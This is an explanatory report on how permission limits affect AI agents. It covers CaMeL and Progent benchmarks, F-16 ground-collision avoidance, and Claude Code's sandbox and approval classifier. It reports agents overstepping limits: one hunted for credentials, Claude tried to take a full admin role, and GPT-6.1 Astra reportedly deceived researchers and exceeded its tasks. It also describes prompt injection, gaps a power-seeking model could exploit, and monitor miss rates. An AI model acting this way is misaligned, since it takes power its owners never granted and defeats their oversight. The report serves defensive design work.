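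1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the data. It writes a short Python program that reads the error log, extracts the cause and emails it to Dana.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the log in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the log and returns the cause of the failure.
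4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. It could refuse to send part of the log to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

An attacker who writes "email me the password file" in the log can change the text that Dana receives, but can't add an email to the program. Useful information in the log can't add a step either, so if the log shows that a second file holds the real cause, the agent will read that file only if the privileged model planned for this.

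Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had already added each tool's output format to its description, because the privileged model has to write code for outputs it hasn't seen.

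These losses occurred with no security policy switched on, so CaMeL never denied a call for lack of permission. Most of the failures came from fixing the plan before seeing any data. Sometimes, when a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it returned data for something similar, and the program continued unchanged. *MetaPI* (2026) also ran CaMeL with its default policy, which allows every call, and attributes all of CaMeL's protection to planning ahead.

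Limiting each agent doesn't necessarily limit a team of agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still worked, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues eliminated these attacks by sending instructions and data separately. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

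### How Progent restricts an agent

Progent, the rule-checking system from the first section, lets the agent plan as it goes and limits its permissions instead. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's latest to-do email.

1. A language model writes the first set of rules from the request. They allow only a search for that email.
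2. Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows and returns an error, so the agent can try something else.
3. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read messages and post to Slack.
4. A logic program called an SMT solver checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. These do, so they need approval.
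5. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This narrows the agent's permissions, so it takes effect immediately.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink. This is close to a direct limit on power-seeking, at least for power gained through tool permissions.

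With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task success about the same. With other models, task success fell at most marginally when there was no attack. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a human reviewer would have had little to do.

But in the main experiments, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the agent could gain any permission that the rule-writing model proposed. The protection is more impressive under these conditions, though the task success is less so. When they instead fixed the rules at the start, fewer tasks succeeded. They therefore found the near-zero loss in the setting that limits growth in permissions the least.

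Designers can also have the system ask the user to confirm a call instead of refusing it. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm any payment above a certain amount. The agent can still make the call if the user approves, but confirming takes the user's time.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

AgentDojo is an easy test for a permission limit. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life, and every one requires a change of plan. For example, a website may ask the agent to log in before it can pay. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

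The table shows how many of the 60 tasks each model completed with no attack. Tool Filter uses a model to choose the tools the task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. DRIFT also plans in advance, but a second check can allow departures from the plan.

| Model | No limit | Tool Filter | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 18 |
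| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Progent barely reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed on AgentDojo, but here it reduced that number by seven eighths. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools. Its mistakes built up until it blocked nearly every useful action in the later steps.

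Longer tasks suffer more because each step is another chance for a wrongful denial. Jing's policy gate, described in the first section, wrongly denied 11.1% of legitimate actions. If a gate had this error rate at every step and one wrongful denial ended the task, 66% of tasks with 3.5 steps would survive, but only 43% of tasks with 7.1 steps. Progent lost more than this estimate with GPT-4o, so its error rate must also have risen, or its errors must have clustered.

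These results are close to a worst case. Li and colleagues designed every task so that a fixed plan would fail, and they told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, because otherwise the agents kept stopping. With an owner who answers questions, agents could complete some of the tasks they lost. The models in the table are also fairly old. The smaller losses of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench suggest that stronger models anticipate more of what they will need, although the tasks also differed.

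For agents that work through a command line, such as the server agent, rules about which commands to allow are hard to make both tight and complete, because one shell command can read, write, delete or start almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to such agents and found that task success fell by 64% to 75% of its original level on three of the four models measured. A simpler gate based on CaMeL reduced task success less, but neither measurably improved security. These results apply to the adaptations tested, not to every version of Progent or CaMeL.

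Limits can also use more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reported a token overhead of 1.88× for CaMeL. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and developers usually pay by the token. An extra check against misleading screen content raised the overhead to 6.57×. Another design, Fides, completed a similar share of tasks but had an overhead of 29.6×, because it sends the full history back to the planning model at every step. The extra tokens reduce capability only if the agent has a fixed budget of money or time.

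### Why the tasks were lost

Installed limits made agents fail some tasks, but few of those tasks needed a permission that a rule against power-seeking would forbid. The table sorts the main results by cause.

| Measurement | Loss | Why the tasks failed | Main type of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Instrumental Choices*, official route blocked | 12 points (inferred) | Finishing required the forbidden action | Constraint cost |
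| CaMeL on AssetOpsBench | 21.6 points | The plan left out a step that turned out to be necessary | Conservatism and learning costs |
| Tool Filter on AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 27 of 32 tasks | The filter removed needed tools at the start | Conservatism cost |
| Progent on AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 28 of 32 tasks | The rules left out needed permissions | Conservatism cost |

The last three rows come from harmless tasks that users wanted done, with tools the owner had already given the agent. A perfect rule against unauthorised power would have allowed nearly all of them. The lost tasks are therefore evidence of how badly current systems predict what an agent needs, and provide very little evidence of how much capability the rule itself removes.

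How a cost is classified depends on the rule the owner wants to enforce. CaMeL enforces a stricter rule, under which nothing the agent reads may add an action to its plan. If the owner wants that rule, losing a task that can't be planned in advance is a constraint cost, and no design that follows the rule can recover the task. If the owner only wants to keep the agent away from administrator rights, the same loss is a conservatism cost. Some of the loss shrinks as models get better at writing plans. That part looks more like a learning cost, because the mechanism already allowed a better program.

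*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that the permissions a system estimates for a task can be too narrow or too broad, so designers have to weigh one error against the other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials, delays and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented. In studies of power-seeking, researchers should also count the permissions an agent held but never needed.

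### Limits built against attackers

The attack tests measure whether an outsider can misuse an agent's permissions, not whether the agent would seek more permissions on its own. Some of the protections depend on the agent not doing so.

CaMeL trusts its privileged model completely. If that model tried to fix a report with an administrator's password, it could write a program that opens the password file and logs in. The program would come entirely from trusted input, so CaMeL's main guarantee would still hold. Only the policy in the fifth step could stop the login, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without one. The 21.6-point loss they measured comes from protection against injected instructions, and a policy on administrator rights could increase it.

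Progent has a similar gap, because a language model writes the first set of rules and the automatic settings accept them without review. A power-seeking model could grant itself broad permissions at the start, before monotonic confinement applies. The owner can close this gap with a permanent rule against administrator logins, which would override any rule the model writes. This rule would not restrict the agent's other work, so its conservatism cost should be far below the losses on AgentDyn, though none of these experiments tested such a rule separately.

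The owner could also keep the password off the server. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable or evasive it is. This holds only if the agent can't reach another copy of the credential.

Like safety filters, such limits don't change what the agent tries to do. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that external enforcement gives the planning model no information about how much privilege each option requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. If a gate is in place, it blocks each such choice, and the agent then has to find the permitted route in the time left.

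Training can reduce these wasted attempts. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks with a reward that accounted for excess privilege. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5% for the training run they selected, and errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend using this training to supplement permission gates, not replace them.

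Much of the 34-point gain may come from training on these tasks, which the original model had not had, so the gain doesn't show that restraint made the model more capable. Comparing the trained model with a second copy, trained on the same tasks but rewarded only for completion, would show how much the privilege penalty reduced task success.

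## Deployed aircraft systems and coding agents

Outside experiments, users rather than researchers decide whether a limit stays on, and they often disable one that gets in their way. Fairly detailed records exist for two cases: a system that takes control from F-16 pilots who are about to hit the ground, and the permission checks in Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic.

### How an F-16 avoids the ground

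Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn or no longer know which way is up. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Cockpit warnings didn't solve the problem. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning and that frequent false alarms erode pilots' trust.

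In September 2014 the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It follows the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the advanced controller and an automatic manoeuvre as the fallback. The project manager's slides, Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, and the requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues describe how it works:

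1. The system scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest ground at each distance.
2. It simulates a recovery from the aircraft's present state: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at 5g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb.
3. It compares the simulated path with the terrain profile, allowing for errors in both.
4. If the path would cut into the profile, the autopilot carries out the recovery. Otherwise the pilot stays in control.
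5. The pilot gets control back as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

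### Why acting late costs little

The designers of Auto GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety margins for low flying or switch the system off.

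To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting criterion, the system may start a recovery no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still just clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system blocks almost nothing that such a pilot wants to do, which keeps the conservatism cost very low. The constraint cost is also close to zero, because no mission requires hitting the ground.

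How long the system can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. At a constant speed $v$, in a dive at angle θ below the horizon, a pull of $n$ times gravity loses this much height before the aircraft is level:

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}\right)$$

An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 metres per second, with its wings already level, loses about 134 metres in a 5g pull-up and about 513 metres in a 2g pull-up. It is descending at 100 metres per second, so the 1.5-second margin adds 150 metres. A system that can pull 5g can therefore wait until about 284 metres to intervene, while one limited to 2g must intervene at about 663 metres. The 2g limit keeps the pilot from using the 379 metres in between, where a 5g system could still recover safely.

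This is a practical problem for small civilian aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally command less than 2g. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) nevertheless found few unwanted activations in 61 hours of test flights. They think choosing among several escape routes can partly make up for a weaker pull.

Waiting also requires an accurate model, as it did for the car's brakes. In the same dive, a 50-metre error in the terrain map corresponds to half a second, a third of the margin.

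A gate on the server agent's administrator logins can also act late. Acting late works less well against power-seeking in general, because the forbidden outcome is unclear and some steps have no late correction equivalent to an aircraft's pull-up.

The off switch in aircraft systems doesn't carry over to coding agents either. Pilots can safely have one because they don't want to crash, but an agent may gain from disabling its own limit.

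### Saves, false alarms and trust

Air Force Magazine reported that Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of its introduction, one of them split seconds before impact during a strafing attack. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) lists the student's recovery in May 2016 as the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it isn't a success rate measured in service.

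Each save makes the capability cost negative for that flight, since a destroyed aircraft can't fly more missions. The published totals count saves but not unwanted activations, and LeClair and colleagues say only that "some nuisance is expected" in military use. Edwards Air Force Base reported that engineers adjusted the predictions and altitude buffers to reduce unwanted activations after a 2010 test programme with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries.

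Interviews give indirect evidence that such activations are rare. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. In earlier research that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that they generally received the system well. If false recoveries had been common, these pilots would probably have viewed the system less favorably.

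Pilots may also change how they fly. The cockpit display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. Some later saves might then come from dives that pilots would never have tried without the system.

### From permission prompts to a sandbox

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally had to get permission before every file change and almost every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges the main drawback, which is that a developer can't start a large task and walk away.

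In October 2025 Anthropic added a *sandbox*, a closed area in which the agent can work without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox's two boundaries. The agent can change files only in the current project folder, and it can reach only approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces both, including on any program the agent starts. If the agent tries to cross a boundary, the user decides whether to let it.

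Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. This saves developers' attention, but the figure doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed. The sandbox also shifts some work to whoever sets it up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the wider network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

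### Automatic approval

The same post introduces auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to approve the agent's riskier actions. Reading files and editing the project need no approval. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first check flagged.

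| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Like the designers of Auto GCAS, Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for less interference. At an error rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one wrongful block over 100 such calls is still about 33%, if the errors are independent. The loss stays small because a block doesn't end the task. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, which usually takes one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. The permission systems that failed so many AgentDyn tasks made more errors, and their errors were harder to recover from.

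Some of the overreaching actions closely resemble power-seeking. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking. In another, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

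In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Because no pilot authorises a crash, Auto GCAS never has to judge whether the pilot has agreed to one.

Human approval has its own weaknesses. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had seen at least 50 prompts refused about 5% of the time. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects,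 but the drop in refusals over a session suggests that the prompts themselves tire people. A limit that constantly interrupts users can therefore reduce productivity while giving little protection.

### No unrestricted group to compare with

Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes offered for review). According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude also works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. Both figures compare one limit with another. Measuring the capability cost would require a comparison with agents that have no limit, and Anthropic doesn't report the output of sessions that start with prompts switched off.

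Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because users choose their own settings. Developers who adopt auto mode early may already give agents the most work, and would then submit more pull requests under any setting. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is also hard to interpret, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

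At Gusto, one of the customers, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode provides real protection without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of a wrongful block. Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions are and which blocks were correct, we can't tell how often the blocks prevented harm and how often they stopped legitimate work.

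Users also adapt what they ask for. A developer who knows that the sandbox can't reach a certain database will stop giving the agent jobs that need it. Those jobs never appear in the record as failures, so the record understates how much the limit reduces what the agent can do. Auto mode, by contrast, can encourage people to hand over longer jobs. Nuro, another customer, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. A fairer test would give the same jobs to agents with and without the limit, assigned at random, on copies of real projects where mistakes do no harm.

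### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also lose capability by not releasing a model at all. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

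Users lost that improvement, at least for a while. The case doesn't show how much performance an architectural limit would remove, because no score fell and OpenAI wasn't testing such a limit. But if the developer's alternative to a restricted model is no model, rather than an unrestricted one, a limit that made the release safe would be worth having even if it substantially reduced capability. A permission gate might have kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its assigned tasks, but it would not have stopped the model from deceiving people.
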